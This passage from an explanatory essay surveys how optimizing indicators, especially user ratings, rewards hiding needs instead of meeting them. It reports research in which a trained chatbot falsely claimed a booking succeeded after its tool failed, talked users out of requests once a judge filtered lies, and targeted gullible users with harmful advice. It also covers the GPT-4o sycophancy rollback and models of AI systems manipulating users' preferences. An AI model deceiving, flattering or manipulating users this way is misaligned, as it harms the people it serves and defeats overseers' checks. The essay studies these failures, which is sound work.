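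The chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model already trained for safety. Another copy of the same model played the user and rated the replies from 1 to 10. Williams and colleagues kept only the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations, which they labeled thumbs up, and the worst-rated sixteenth, which they labeled thumbs down. They trained the chatbot to write more replies like those in the thumbs-up conversations and fewer like those in the thumbs-down ones. They repeated the process with new conversations from the updated chatbot until the ratings stopped rising.

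Before training, the model rarely did anything wrong. When the tool failed for a user who was thinking of going to a film festival, the model mentioned a technical issue and offered to try again. Within a few rounds of training, it had learned to hide such errors.

In one conversation after training, a user wanted a table for two at a rooftop restaurant to celebrate an anniversary. The reservation system was down, and the error message included an instruction not to provide false information. The chatbot replied that it had booked the table for Friday, September 13, at 7:30 p.m. and wished the couple a wonderful time.

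Williams and colleagues found three main ways in which the trained model avoided admitting an error.

| What the chatbot does | What the user believes | Does she still want the booking? | Closest match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims that it made the booking | She has a table | She thinks she has it | Dissolving |
| Asks for more details, as if nothing had happened | The booking is under way | Yes | Suppressing |
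| Suggests that she may not want to go | Going may be a bad idea | Perhaps not | Dissolving, sometimes with redirecting |

A false claim of success ends her request by changing what she believes, as the promised refund did in Vending-Bench. This only loosely matches dissolving, because the effect is temporary. She still wants to eat at the restaurant, and she will learn the truth when she arrives, after she has rated the conversation.

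The term "suppressing" fits even less well when a chatbot carries on as if it hadn't made an error. The user can still complain, but she has no reason to because she doesn't know about the error.

Talking a user out of a booking is the clearest case of dissolving. Another version of the trained chatbot did this to the film festival user, who had worried that reading subtitles for several films might be tiring. It agreed that it could be and suggested that she try a shorter film or a trailer before buying a pass. The trailer is also a substitute for what she asked for, so the response is partly redirecting.

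The advice isn't obviously bad, since she had raised the subtitles herself. But the chatbot gave it instead of telling her that the tool had failed. The experiment can't show whether the chatbot would have been equally discouraging if the tool had worked, because the tool never did.

Williams and colleagues call all of this *feedback gaming*, which means getting good ratings by exploiting flaws in how people give them. They reserve the stronger term *feedback tampering* for deeper and more lasting changes, such as changes to a person's values. By that standard, even the user who gives up on the festival has probably changed less than Alice, the hypothetical user whose assistant soothed her until she no longer wanted a better diet.

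### Would a more reliable tool help?

Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a booking tool that always fails is unrealistic. A chatbot that could earn good ratings honestly might be less likely to cheat.

An experiment with coding models gives this idea some support. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, trained two small models on programming problems and let them rewrite the tests that graded their answers. The models first tried to cheat and failed, then tried to solve the problems properly, and went back to cheating when honest solutions earned too little reward. Given easier problems, one model kept solving them honestly, but the other still went back to cheating.

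But the booking chatbot can detect when the tool has failed, so good ratings for real bookings don't train it to be honest about failed ones. Suppose the tool fails in only 50 of 1,000 conversations, the chatbot admits it every time, and those admissions get the lowest ratings. The worst-rated sixteenth, about 62 conversations, gets a thumbs down. That group includes all 50 admissions, which make up about four-fifths of the examples that training teaches the chatbot to avoid.

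Real users are surely more forgiving than this, and some would give an honest apology a thumbs up. But when they rate the chatbot, they can't tell a false booking from a real one, so the false claim will score better as long as they prefer a booking to an apology.

### Singling out the susceptible 2%

No user of the booking chatbot can see the error, but users' other weaknesses vary from person to person. Williams and colleagues used a therapy setting to test whether a chatbot would learn to exploit these weaknesses selectively.

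The simulated users had problems such as gambling, drinking or violent anger. A memory file described each user's history and character. Most users were independent and rated sound advice higher. The rest were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot, and rated it higher when it encouraged them to give in to temptation.

Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage them while giving the others appropriate advice. One example compares two versions of Mateo, a restaurant owner who shouts at his staff and snaps at his wife. Both send the same message asking for help with anger, and their files differ only in character traits. The chatbot praises the independent Mateo for facing the harm he is causing and offers to explore its roots. It tells the susceptible Mateo that his staff and family are weak, and that his wife should be more submissive.

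An example with invented ratings shows why training favors this. Suppose independent users rate sound advice 7 and encouragement 3, while susceptible users rate sound advice 4 and encouragement 9.

| What the chatbot does | Average rating when 2% are susceptible |
|---|---|
| Gives everyone sound advice | 6.94 |
| Encourages everyone | 3.12 |
| Encourages only the susceptible | 7.04 |

Encouraging everyone would sharply lower the ratings, so training won't produce a chatbot that does this. Encouraging only the susceptible users raises the average from 6.94 to 7.04, which a developer would probably interpret as a slight improvement in the chatbot.

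The small share of susceptible users offers less protection than it seems to. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs*, a shorter account of the work, argues that their number probably matters more than their percentage. A language model can learn about Paris even if Paris makes up far less than 5% of its training data. If a million people rate a chatbot and 2% of them are susceptible, those 20,000 people may be plenty to learn from. Yet a developer who reads 100 random conversations should expect only two to come from susceptible users.

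A file that describes a user as gullible makes it easy for the chatbot to identify that user as susceptible, so Williams and colleagues also tried less obvious clues. Half of the users were susceptible, and in one version the files differed only in that these users liked red and the others liked blue. The chatbot learned to exploit this difference faster than it had with the original descriptions, perhaps because the word "gullible" had made it behave more cautiously.

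In another version, the two kinds of user looked identical at first, and the chatbot could tell them apart only by talking to them. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of conversations with the others. With weaker clues, it targeted susceptible users less precisely, so it spared some of them but behaved harmfully toward some other users who would have gotten good advice if it had known more about them.

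### Two remedies

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety training into every round, using public collections of conversations in which people had marked the safer or more helpful answer. This reduced harm slightly in some settings but had little effect overall, even when safety examples made up 75% of the training data.

Another model, GPT-4o-mini, then judged the conversations and removed harmful ones before training. Of the several versions tested, one scored harm on a five-point scale and another used the rejected conversations as examples of what to avoid. Filtering often reduced the harmful behavior, but no version worked best everywhere.

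In the therapy and politics settings, the judge removed most of the clearly harmful conversations, yet the chatbot could still learn to be harmful from the borderline ones that remained. The researchers suggest that it extrapolated from these. Suppose a reply slightly indulgent about gambling gets a better rating than a neutral one, and both pass the filter. Training makes the chatbot more indulgent, and after several rounds it may tell people to bet their savings. If this explanation is right, removing every harmful example isn't enough, because training on the ratings of the harmless ones can still make the chatbot harmful.

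Filtering backfired in the booking setting. The judge caught false claims of success, so the chatbot stopped making them and learned to talk users out of booking instead. The discouraging reply about the film festival came from a chatbot trained with this filter. The judge's input included the failed tool call, and its instructions defined hiding an error from the user as deception, but many such replies still passed the filter.

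The filter may have left users worse off in one respect, by making failures harder to notice. A couple who arrive at a restaurant and find no reservation know that the chatbot misled them, but someone who decides that subtitles are too tiring may never find out that the tool failed, so she has nothing to complain about later.

### Tests that missed the problem

Williams and colleagues also gave the trained models three standard tests, on which higher scores are worse. Two measure *sycophancy*, the tendency to flatter people or agree with them at the expense of accuracy. The first checks whether a model changes its answer to a factual question when the user suggests one, and the second checks whether it praises a piece of work more when the user says she likes it. The third measures how readily a model produces toxic text.

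| Model | Sycophancy in answers | Sycophancy in feedback | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training on ratings | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Booking | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy, all users susceptible | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy, 2% susceptible | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy, with safety data added | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Politics | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.15 |

The booking model had learned to deceive its users, but its scores were unchanged to two decimal places. Scores did change somewhat for the therapy model trained only on susceptible users and for the politics model, which had learned to agree with extreme views. But the therapy model that targeted 2% of users scored slightly better than the original.

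The therapy model trained with safety data had the most misleading scores. It did better than the original model on every test, even though the added data had done little to stop its harmful behavior with users, so a company choosing between the two by test scores would have picked the harmful one.

The tests never present the situations in which the models had learned to misbehave, because they contain no failed bookings and no files describing a gullible user. In a comment on the shorter account, one of the researchers guessed that scores would be much worse if the test questions included a description of a susceptible user.

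A model's written reasoning was not a reliable warning of harmful advice either. When the researchers gave trained therapy models a private scratchpad, the models occasionally wrote openly about exploiting the user, but much more often they justified the harmful advice as good for him. In one case, the model had read that thousands of doctors were certain a user would die if he took methamphetamine. It concluded that the doctors were wrong and recommended the drug.

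### What carries over to real users

The users in these experiments were language models with instructions about how to react. Real people who are tempted to gamble have no written profile describing them as trusting everything a chatbot tells them, and nobody knows how many would reward bad advice. Some of the set-ups also made the hypothesized result more likely. In one, users who followed harmful advice, such as skipping a dose of medication, always had a good experience and then rated the chatbot more highly.

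Llama-3-8B-Instruct was a small model even in 2024, and current models are far more capable. Three versions of Google's Gemma 2, the largest more than three times the size of the Llama model, gave similar results, so the effect isn't unique to Llama. The effect of greater capability is less clear. A more capable model might resist flawed ratings because of better safety training, or it might be better at finding replies that exploit them.

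Williams and colleagues respond that their argument requires only that a small minority of users behave like the simulated ones and that a chatbot can recognize them. They also point out that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm happened on some of the few platforms publicly known to train on user feedback. This is weak evidence, because those platforms offer AI companions, which may attract more vulnerable people.

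Paid raters are a partial safeguard. A chatbot usually knows nothing about the person hired to rate its answers, so it can learn tricks that work on raters in general but can't tailor them to one person. Users reveal a lot about themselves, especially if the chatbot remembers earlier conversations.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model used by ChatGPT, within days of releasing it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

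OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user ratings probably made the problem worse.

A modest change in the mixture of the primary signal and user ratings can have a large effect. Suppose a user asks about a risky business plan. An honest answer scores 8 on the primary signal and 6 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 6 on the primary signal and 9 on user ratings.

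| Weight on user ratings | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7.6 | 6.6 |
| 50% | 7.0 | 7.5 |

Training favors the flattering answer once user ratings have more than 40% of the weight. Below that, the developer can benefit from the ratings without training the model to flatter people about their plans. OpenAI similarly defends using the ratings because a thumbs down usually means something went wrong.

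The flattery in this example is a kind of redirecting, because the user needed an assessment of her plan and got approval instead. If the approval convinces her that the plan is sound and she stops looking for criticism, it also dissolves her wish for an assessment.

User approval also helped the update pass its final checks. Before release, OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users, and their ratings, preferences and usage suggested that they liked it. A model that had learned to please users was likely to do well in a trial that measured their approval. OpenAI's other tests looked good too, but none of its release tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' response.

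OpenAI finished releasing the model on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it had concluded from early usage and feedback that something was wrong, and it changed the model's instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version. User feedback had helped cause the problem and also helped reveal it, though revealing it took a much larger group of users.

OpenAI's account is the best available evidence that ratings can have this effect in a deployed chatbot, but it doesn't show how much of the effect came from the ratings. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. A firmer answer would require training the same update without the new ratings signal.

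Afterward, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to block a release over a model's behavior even when user trials look good. It had said earlier, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give long-term satisfaction much more weight. That should help with a user whose business fails six months later, but it would do less for someone like Alice, who ends up satisfied because her assistant has changed what she wants.

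### How people rate conversations that may harm them

The simulations assume that some people give good ratings to conversations that are bad for them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) supports that assumption with data from real conversations with Anthropic's Claude. The study used AI classifiers to analyze 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. It looked for *disempowerment potential*, meaning a risk that the conversation would lead the user to hold false beliefs, make value judgments that weren't really her own, or act in ways that didn't fit her values.

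Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. But moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. Claude usually created the risk of false beliefs by validating what users already thought, and rarely by making something up. For example, some users suspected that relatives or government agencies were stalking them, and Claude told them they were right.

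Sharma and colleagues studied ratings using conversations on which users had submitted feedback. For all three kinds of risk, conversations with a moderate or severe risk got a thumbs up more often than the baseline.

By itself, this doesn't prove that people were rewarding the risky part. Risky conversations are more often about personal matters, and people may give higher ratings after talking to a chatbot about a breakup than after it fixes their code. A second test ruled out the subject as an explanation by comparing different answers to the same invented prompts. The researchers scored the answers with a model that Anthropic had trained to rate how helpful, honest and harmless answers are, and it sometimes gave the more disempowering answer a higher score.

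Some people sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had written, regretted it immediately and came back to say things like "it wasn't me". According to Anthropic's summary, *Disempowerment patterns in real world AI usage*, users tend to rate conversations like these poorly once they appear to have acted on them. Regret was less common among people who had come to believe something false. Most of those who acted on a conspiracy theory that Claude had supported kept believing it.

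Sharma and colleagues measured risk more than harm, since they could see only what people typed. They also offer a more favorable explanation for the ratings, that many people sincerely want to hand over some decisions. Someone who asks Claude to write a difficult message may be glad of the help and never regret it. The study shows that ratings would reward the behavior it measured if a developer trained on them without a strong enough counterweight. It doesn't show that Claude learned any of this behavior from ratings or that, like the therapy model, it singled out susceptible users.

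## Which objectives invite the failure

In all five cases, someone can improve a count without giving people what they need. The cases differ in who can do it and how.

| Case | What counts as success | Who can change the count | How, without serving anyone | Safeguards | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intercom's Fin | Conversations that end after an answer | Intercom, or the business using Fin | Make an employee harder to reach, so customers give up | Deduction if the customer returns to the same conversation | How many silent customers still have their problem |
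| Report buttons | A short queue and a high proactive rate | The platform | Add steps to the form | Sampled estimates of prevalence, EU law | How many valid reports the extra steps stop |
| Medicare's WISeR pilot | Refusals that stand | The reviewing firm | Refuse valid requests from clinics that rarely resubmit | Clinician review, resubmission, audits | How much of the missing treatment patients needed |
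| Recommenders | Clicks and viewing time | The algorithm and the people who tune it | Change users' tastes or exploit their weaknesses | Users may notice and click less | Whether training favors posts because they change people |
| Chatbots trained on ratings | Thumbs up | The model, through training | Hide failures, flatter users or talk them out of requests | Other reward signals, sycophancy tests | How many real users reward bad answers |

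Intercom and the WISeR firms earn their fees under written terms. A company can profit from a flaw in those terms only if somebody there notices it, decides to use it and gets colleagues to go along. Some people will refuse, and others will worry about losing the contract. Outsiders can also read the terms and object, as bosbeest did on Intercom's forum.

A trained system can develop the same failure without anyone choosing it. For example, no one told the booking chatbot to hide errors. Training can also be much more selective than a company's procedures. A 20-step reporting form puts off anyone impatient, while the therapy chatbot learned to give bad advice to 2% of its users and sound advice to the rest.

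Contracts are easier to repair than training objectives. CMS could rule out fees for refusals over technical errors by adding a sentence to its guide. But when Williams and colleagues filtered out the chatbot's false claims of success, it learned to talk users out of booking instead. Companies also look for new loopholes, but a person has to find each one, while training can find them automatically.

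A contract can also become a training objective, if Intercom tunes Fin on revenue or a Medicare reviewer tunes its software on fees. Outsiders would struggle to detect this. In *Letter from Ranking Member Blumenthal to UHC*, Senator Blumenthal (2025) complained to the insurer UnitedHealthcare that regulators and the public lack the information to detect misuse of prior authorization. A Senate subcommittee had recommended that insurers report more about their denials and AI's role in them.

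Forms, phone menus and refusal letters mostly suppress needs, while feeds and chatbots can also dissolve them. Many safeguards are less useful against dissolving, because someone who no longer wants a thing has no reason to use them. When a need is only suppressed, a determined customer can return to Fin, and a determined clinic can resubmit a request.

### A help desk with a limited budget

Suppose 1,000 people ask a help desk for something. Serving a request costs 6, eliminating it costs 1, and the budget is 3,000.

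| What the manager does | Served | Eliminated | Still open | Money left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serves people until the money runs out | 500 | 0 | 500 | 0 |
| Clears every request, serving as many as possible | 400 | 600 | 0 | 0 |
| Eliminates every request | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 2,000 |

A manager judged on open requests can get a perfect score without serving anyone, even though serving 500 people would earn her a bad one. The middle row shows what a well-meaning manager might do if ordered to clear the queue. She serves 400 people, 100 fewer than she could have served without the order, because removing the other 600 from the queue also costs money.

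A budget of 6,000 would let her serve everyone. But eliminating every request would leave 5,000 of it unspent, so a larger budget helps only if nobody rewards her for saving money.

Persistent customers raise the cost of elimination. Suppose a person the desk has put off comes back with probability *p*, and putting her off again costs another 1 each time. The average cost of getting rid of her is then 1/(1 − *p*). Serving her costs 6, so getting rid of her costs less unless *p* is at least 5/6, or about 83%.

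The failure pays when three conditions hold:

1. The objective depends only on the indicator.
2. The system can change the indicator without serving the need.
3. Doing so costs less than serving the need, counting any penalties.

Facebook's prevalence estimate does not meet the first condition, because it depends on what people see, not on what they report. A shop does not meet the second if customers complain to an independent body whose records the shop cannot change. The third is not met when serving the user costs very little. Fin can answer a question about opening hours for almost nothing, so there is little to gain from wearing that customer out, but there is more to gain when the customer wants a $60 refund. At the other extreme, serving the user was impossible with the simulated booking tool, which failed every time.

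Under these conditions the failure is rewarded, but it isn't certain to happen. A manager may have scruples about it, and training may never find the behavior that would be rewarded.

### A person whose judgment can change

The help desk's customers want the same thing throughout, whereas Carroll and colleagues model a person whose judgment can change, partly because of what the AI system does.

At each step, the system takes an action, *a*. The person is in a "cognitive state", *θ*, which includes anything that affects her judgment, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions. *R*(*θ*, *a*) is the score she would give the action in that state. The action may also move her into another state, where she would score the same action differently. In the full model, the score can also depend on the outside world.

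A designer who wants a high total score therefore has to choose which version of the person does the scoring. Let *θ*₀ be the person's state at the start, *θ*ₜ their state at step *t*, and *θ*ₙ their state after the last of *n* steps. Σ means the sum of the scores over all steps.

| Objective | What the system maximizes, on average | Who judges each action | Similar systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Σ *R*(*θ*ₜ, *a*ₜ) | The person as she is at that step | Recommenders that use reinforcement learning |
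| Final reward | Σ *R*(*θ*ₙ, *a*ₜ) | The person as she is at the end | Chatbots trained on people's judgments of finished answers |
| Initial reward | Σ *R*(*θ*₀, *a*ₜ) | The person as she was at the start | Systems that learn her preferences once, then optimize for them |
| One-step reward | *R*(*θ*ₜ, *a*ₜ) at each step | The person as she is now, ignoring all later steps | Recommenders trained on the next click |

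The matches in the last column are loose, as Carroll and colleagues acknowledge, and some real systems resemble more than one row.

A policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, influences the person if it changes how likely she is to pass through some sequence of states, compared with a policy *π*₀ that always does nothing. An objective has an *influence incentive* if every best-scoring policy *π*\* influences her, meaning that P(*θ*₀, …, *θ*ₙ₋₁ | *π*\*) ≠ P(*θ*₀, …, *θ*ₙ₋₁ | *π*₀).

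If at least one best-scoring policy leaves the person as she would otherwise have been, the objective allows influence without requiring it. The definition of an influence incentive doesn't require the change itself to raise the score. If every best-scoring policy for X's feed promoted activists because their posts drew immediate clicks, and those posts happened to change readers' opinions, the objective would have an influence incentive. This case would not count as tampering under Kasirzadeh and Evans's test.

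The definition also leaves out much of what goes wrong at help desks. A customer who gives up in a phone menu still judges the shop the same way she did before. The menu has suppressed her request without influencing her as the definition requires.

### Bob and the conspiracy videos

Carroll and colleagues illustrate the objectives with the example of Bob, who dislikes conspiracy videos. If the system shows him one, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants more. If it then does nothing for a step, he goes back to normal.

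| Bob's state | Score for showing a video | Score for doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −100 | +10 |
| Conspiracy theorist | +100 | −100 |

Under real-time reward, the first video scores −100 because ordinary Bob judges it. Every later video scores +100.

| Number of steps | Total for always doing nothing | Total for always showing videos |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
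| 10 | 100 | 800 |

When the horizon is three steps or longer, the best policy turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist and keeps him that way. Optimizing final reward is worse, because it takes only one video. The video turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, and he then rates it +100 in retrospect.

A system that optimizes initial reward or one-step reward leaves Bob alone if he starts out ordinary, but keeps showing him videos if he already believes in conspiracies. If Bob later stopped believing in them by chance, only the initial-reward system would show him videos again over his objections, because the Bob it started with would have approved. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in".

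Defending real-time reward on the grounds that Bob gains more than he loses assumes that a point of satisfaction means the same to both versions of him. Another of the paper's examples shows how badly this assumption can fail.

| The person's state | Score for influencing her | Score for doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | 5 |
| Influenced | 20 | 25 |

In one example, a person prefers to be left alone whether or not a system has influenced her. But once influenced, she gives everything a higher score, so influencing her still raises the total. Over ten steps, doing nothing scores 50, while influencing her until the last step and then stopping scores 185. A chatbot could raise its ratings in the same way by putting users in a generous mood before they rated it.

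### Alice and her diet

Alice asked for help with eating better, and her assistant soothed her worries instead. Suppose that while she is worried, she rates a week of encouragement at 6 and a week of soothing at −5. Suppose also that one week of soothing stops her worrying, and that she rates each later week of soothing at 9.

| Objective | Ten weeks of encouragement | Ten weeks of soothing |
|---|---|---|
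| Real-time reward | 60 | 76 |
| Final reward | 60 | 90 |
| Initial reward | 60 | −50 |
| One-step reward, first week | 6 | −5 |

Real-time and final reward favor soothing Alice, while initial and one-step reward favor helping her eat well. None of the formulas includes her health, only her opinions at different times. Using initial reward leads to protecting her health here because she happened to start out wanting what she needed.

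Charlie, another of the paper's hypothetical users, talks to a therapy chatbot and at first endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. A system that relies on his first judgments would encourage those patterns, even if he would eventually have questioned them on his own.

An assistant that optimizes initial reward can also change the person it is supposed to respect. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek has a great ambition to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. If his assistant talks him into it, he will hate the life and score each step of it −10. Initial reward still favors pushing him into poetry and keeping him there.

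Carroll and colleagues argue that the scores may not contain enough information for a formula to separate good influence from bad. In their example, Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and she doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her into exercising. Once she has energy, she is glad of the nudges and wants them even for times when she is tired. Her scores are the same as Bob's, with nudges in place of videos. Many people would let the trainer nudge Diana but would not let the feed convert Bob, yet a formula that uses only the scores has to treat the two cases alike.

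*Constructive Alignment* (2026) takes up the model and similarly concludes that designers can't say what an aligned system should do until they decide which of a person's changing preferences count. It treats influence as unavoidable and not necessarily bad. Carroll and colleagues also compare four other objectives, some designed to limit influence, which have problems of their own.

### Longer and shorter horizons

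The *horizon* is how many steps ahead a system considers. Bob's case suggests keeping it short, since real-time reward with a horizon of one or two steps would have left him alone. A longer horizon gives a system time to change someone and more time to gain reward from the change.

Carroll and colleagues prove a general result for a simplified setting in which a person has two cognitive states and cannot return from the second to the first. If the average score per step is higher after the change than it could be without it, real-time reward creates an influence incentive once the horizon is long enough. The loss from changing the person happens only once, so any lasting gain eventually makes up for it. For example, if a platform loses 300 clicks by changing a user and then gains two extra clicks a day, it recovers the loss after 150 days.

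But short horizons cause trouble too. A recommender optimized only for the next click is rewarded for showing clickbait. Users who fall for it lose trust in the recommendations and click less later, but a one-step objective doesn't count those lost clicks. According to Carroll and colleagues, this was one reason YouTube tried longer horizons, successfully.

A longer horizon may replace clickbait with something worse, because a system that plans months ahead could learn to build addictive habits in users. A one-step system could not plan this, but shortening the horizon again would bring back the clickbait. Carroll and colleagues offer this as a hypothetical and say that nobody knows whether real recommenders have learned harmful long-term strategies.

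In some cases, influencing the user scores higher only at medium-length horizons. In one of the paper's examples, a system earns 1 point per step if it leaves the user as she is. If it influences her, it loses 10 points in each of the first two steps, then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on, one point less each step.

| Horizon | Total without influence | Total with influence |
|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 5 | 4 |
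| 10 steps | 10 | 24 |
| 20 steps | 20 | −11 |

Influence yields a higher reward at horizons of 6 to 15 steps. A designer who tested horizons of 5 and 20 steps would find nothing wrong and might choose 10.

A system's true horizon is also hard to determine. In 2016 YouTube chose each recommendation to maximize how long the user would keep watching in that session. Although the system picked one video at a time, its objective extended beyond that step, because the length of a session also depends on later videos, including the system's own later picks. Carroll and colleagues argue that, in a simple setting, repeatedly retraining such a system on its own results produces the same policy as planning ahead.

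### Armstrong and Shah on assistants that learn

A designer could have the assistant learn the person's preferences as it goes instead of fixing them in advance. In 2020 the AI safety researchers Stuart Armstrong and Rohin Shah argued online about whether such an assistant would satisfy people's preferences or change them.

In *Optimisation in manipulating humans*, Armstrong, who co-wrote the model of viewers and cliffhangers, had already raised a worry much like Russell's about any AI whose task is to satisfy human preferences.

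*How should AIs update a prior over human preferences?* argues that an assistant can update its guess about what someone wants from her behavior only if it also makes assumptions about how behavior relates to preferences. Someone who keeps ordering the Sichuan hot pot at a restaurant probably likes it, but we can't conclude that if she owes money to the mobster who owns the restaurant and sometimes cooks there. One common assumption is that people know what they want and act on it, apart from random mistakes. An assistant that assumed this could give a person heroin, watch her ask for more and conclude that heroin is what she wants.

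Shah thought the danger depended on the system's design. Suppose one part of the system estimates the person's preferences and another part acts to get a high score from the estimator. If the acting part has a better model of the world than the estimator, it will manipulate the estimate. It will give the person heroin because it predicts that the estimator will then infer a preference that is easy to satisfy.

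Shah contrasted this with an *assistance game*, in which a single system both learns and acts. The system's score depends on a person's fixed preference, which it isn't told. Suppose it assigns a 50% probability to her preferring tea and 50% to coffee. Her answer would make it certain of one, but averaged over her possible answers, its estimate is still 50% for each. Even if coffee is cheaper, the system can't gain by pressuring her to say "coffee", since that answer would be no evidence of the preference it is scored on. Such a system might still give someone heroin as a test and wrongly conclude that she loves it, but Shah's point was that this would be a mistake rather than manipulation of its own learning.

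Armstrong replied in *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins* that the mistake could have the same result as the rigging. Suppose the assistant can predict that a person will refuse heroin if asked first, but will ask for more if she gets it first. If it assumes that she always knows what she wants, it has to find a preference that fits both facts, such as "I don't want heroin if you ask me first, but I do if you give it to me before asking." The best way to satisfy that preference is to give her heroin without asking. The assistant reaches this result without tricking any part of itself or needing an experiment.

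Banning every change of preference would not help either. Armstrong imagines someone who feels sick at the thought of strawberries but would come to love them after a few tries. Most people would let an assistant gently argue for strawberries, but nobody would let it force heroin on her. In an earlier post, *Heroin model AI manipulates unmanipulatable reward*, he noted that a single sock could replace heroin in the model, and the person would then look for the other sock. The formal structure can stay the same even though the behavior becomes harmless. Bob and Diana raise the same difficulty.

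Shah and Armstrong disagreed less than they first seemed to. Shah replied that he had meant only that the best policy in an assistance game doesn't rig its own learning. He agreed that it would probably be unsafe to assume people are rational, and that assistance games don't come close to solving the problem of how people acquire new preferences. Armstrong added a note to his post saying he had misunderstood Shah.

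Shah's distinction helps a designer find the fault, though it makes little difference to the person who has been given heroin. If one part of a system is misleading another, joining the two may fix the problem, but it won't correct a bad assumption about people.

Later that year, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) analyzed rigging mathematically in *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online*. They call a learning process "unriggable" if the system's actions cannot change what it expects, on average, to learn, as in the honest question about tea and coffee. According to Armstrong's summary, *Learning and manipulating learning*, for any process that can be rigged, there is some assignment of rewards to the possible goals under which the best policy is certain to do worse on every goal than it could have.

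A commenter on the summary described a system that is certain from the start that its goal is to make its teacher smile. Its learning is unriggable because nothing it does can change that goal, but it still has a strong incentive to inject her with a drug that makes her smile. Protecting the learning process from manipulation doesn't protect the person if the goal itself is an indicator that the system can change by acting on her.

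### Reading low spending as low need

A system can also miss a need without moving any indicator, because the indicator was already misleading when the system began to use it.

Some American hospitals and insurers offer patients with complex illnesses extra care, such as specially trained nurses and additional primary-care visits (Scientific American, *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*). Many chose the patients using an algorithm that predicted each person's health care costs, on the theory that sicker people cost more.

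*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score. The health system spent less on Black patients because of unequal access to care. Correcting the disparity would have raised the Black share of patients who received extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

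The algorithm was designed to predict costs, and it did so equally well for Black and white patients, according to *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that cost would have passed the usual checks of reliability. Those checks test whether a measure behaves consistently and predicts what it should, and cost did both.

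Only the first of the three conditions held here. The objective depended on spending alone, but the algorithm could not lower anyone's spending and would not have scored better by doing so. Other parts of the health system had kept spending low for years, and the algorithm treated the low spending as good health.

A failure in one system can therefore cause a failure in another. Suppose a reviewer wrongly refuses a patient's $500 injection. Her spending falls by $500, and an algorithm that predicts need from past spending may then rank her as healthier, even though she still needs the injection.

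On October 25, 2019, the day the study appeared, New York's regulators wrote to UnitedHealth Group, whose subsidiary Optum sold the algorithm. In the letter, quoted in the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm*, they told the company to show that the algorithm did not discriminate or to stop using it. A report in the AI Incident Database quotes their objection to "relying on historic spending" to decide which patients come first.

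*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* notes that the study examined a single algorithm at one academic medical center, so its figures may not apply elsewhere. It also says that Obermeyer and colleagues later developed a much fairer and more accurate version. That version predicted something closer to illness. Most of the five cases would be harder to fix this way, because hospitals already had records of patients' chronic conditions, while Intercom has no record of whether a silent customer's printer works.

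### Objectives that reward keeping a need alive

Scoring a system by the number of complaints rewards it for making a need disappear. Scoring it by engagement can reward it for letting the need persist, because a person whose need is met may stop coming back.

Suppose a lonely woman opens an app 20 times a month. The app could show her a local choir, where she would make friends, or it could show her videos that distract her for an evening without making her less lonely.

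| What the app shows her | Visits in the first month | Visits in each of the next 11 months | Total for the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| The choir | 20 | 5 | 75 |
| Distracting videos | 20 | 20 | 240 |

An app measured by visits scores more than three times as high if it leaves the user lonely. This doesn't require changing what she wants. She can want friends all year and return to the app each evening because she has none.

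A one-step objective would score the choir and the videos equally in the first month, since she visits 20 times either way. Only a longer horizon rewards the app for withholding the choir. With complaints, a longer horizon tends to have the opposite effect. A customer who gave up in June may take her business elsewhere in December, so a company that plans that far ahead has a reason to serve her.

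Engagement is a reasonable measure for the many needs that return however well someone meets them. A person who reads the news on Monday will want it again on Tuesday, so a news app that serves her well will get more visits. Engagement works badly for needs that a good service would end, such as finding a job, a partner or a way to sleep at night, because the best outcome for the user reduces the number of visits.

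## When ending a want is real help

A patient with a cold asks her doctor for an antibiotic. The doctor explains that antibiotics act on bacteria, not on the viruses that cause colds, and she leaves without a prescription. The doctor ended her request by changing what she believed, just as the shop's agent did by blaming the kettle customer's tap water. But the doctor told the truth, and the pills would not have helped her get well.

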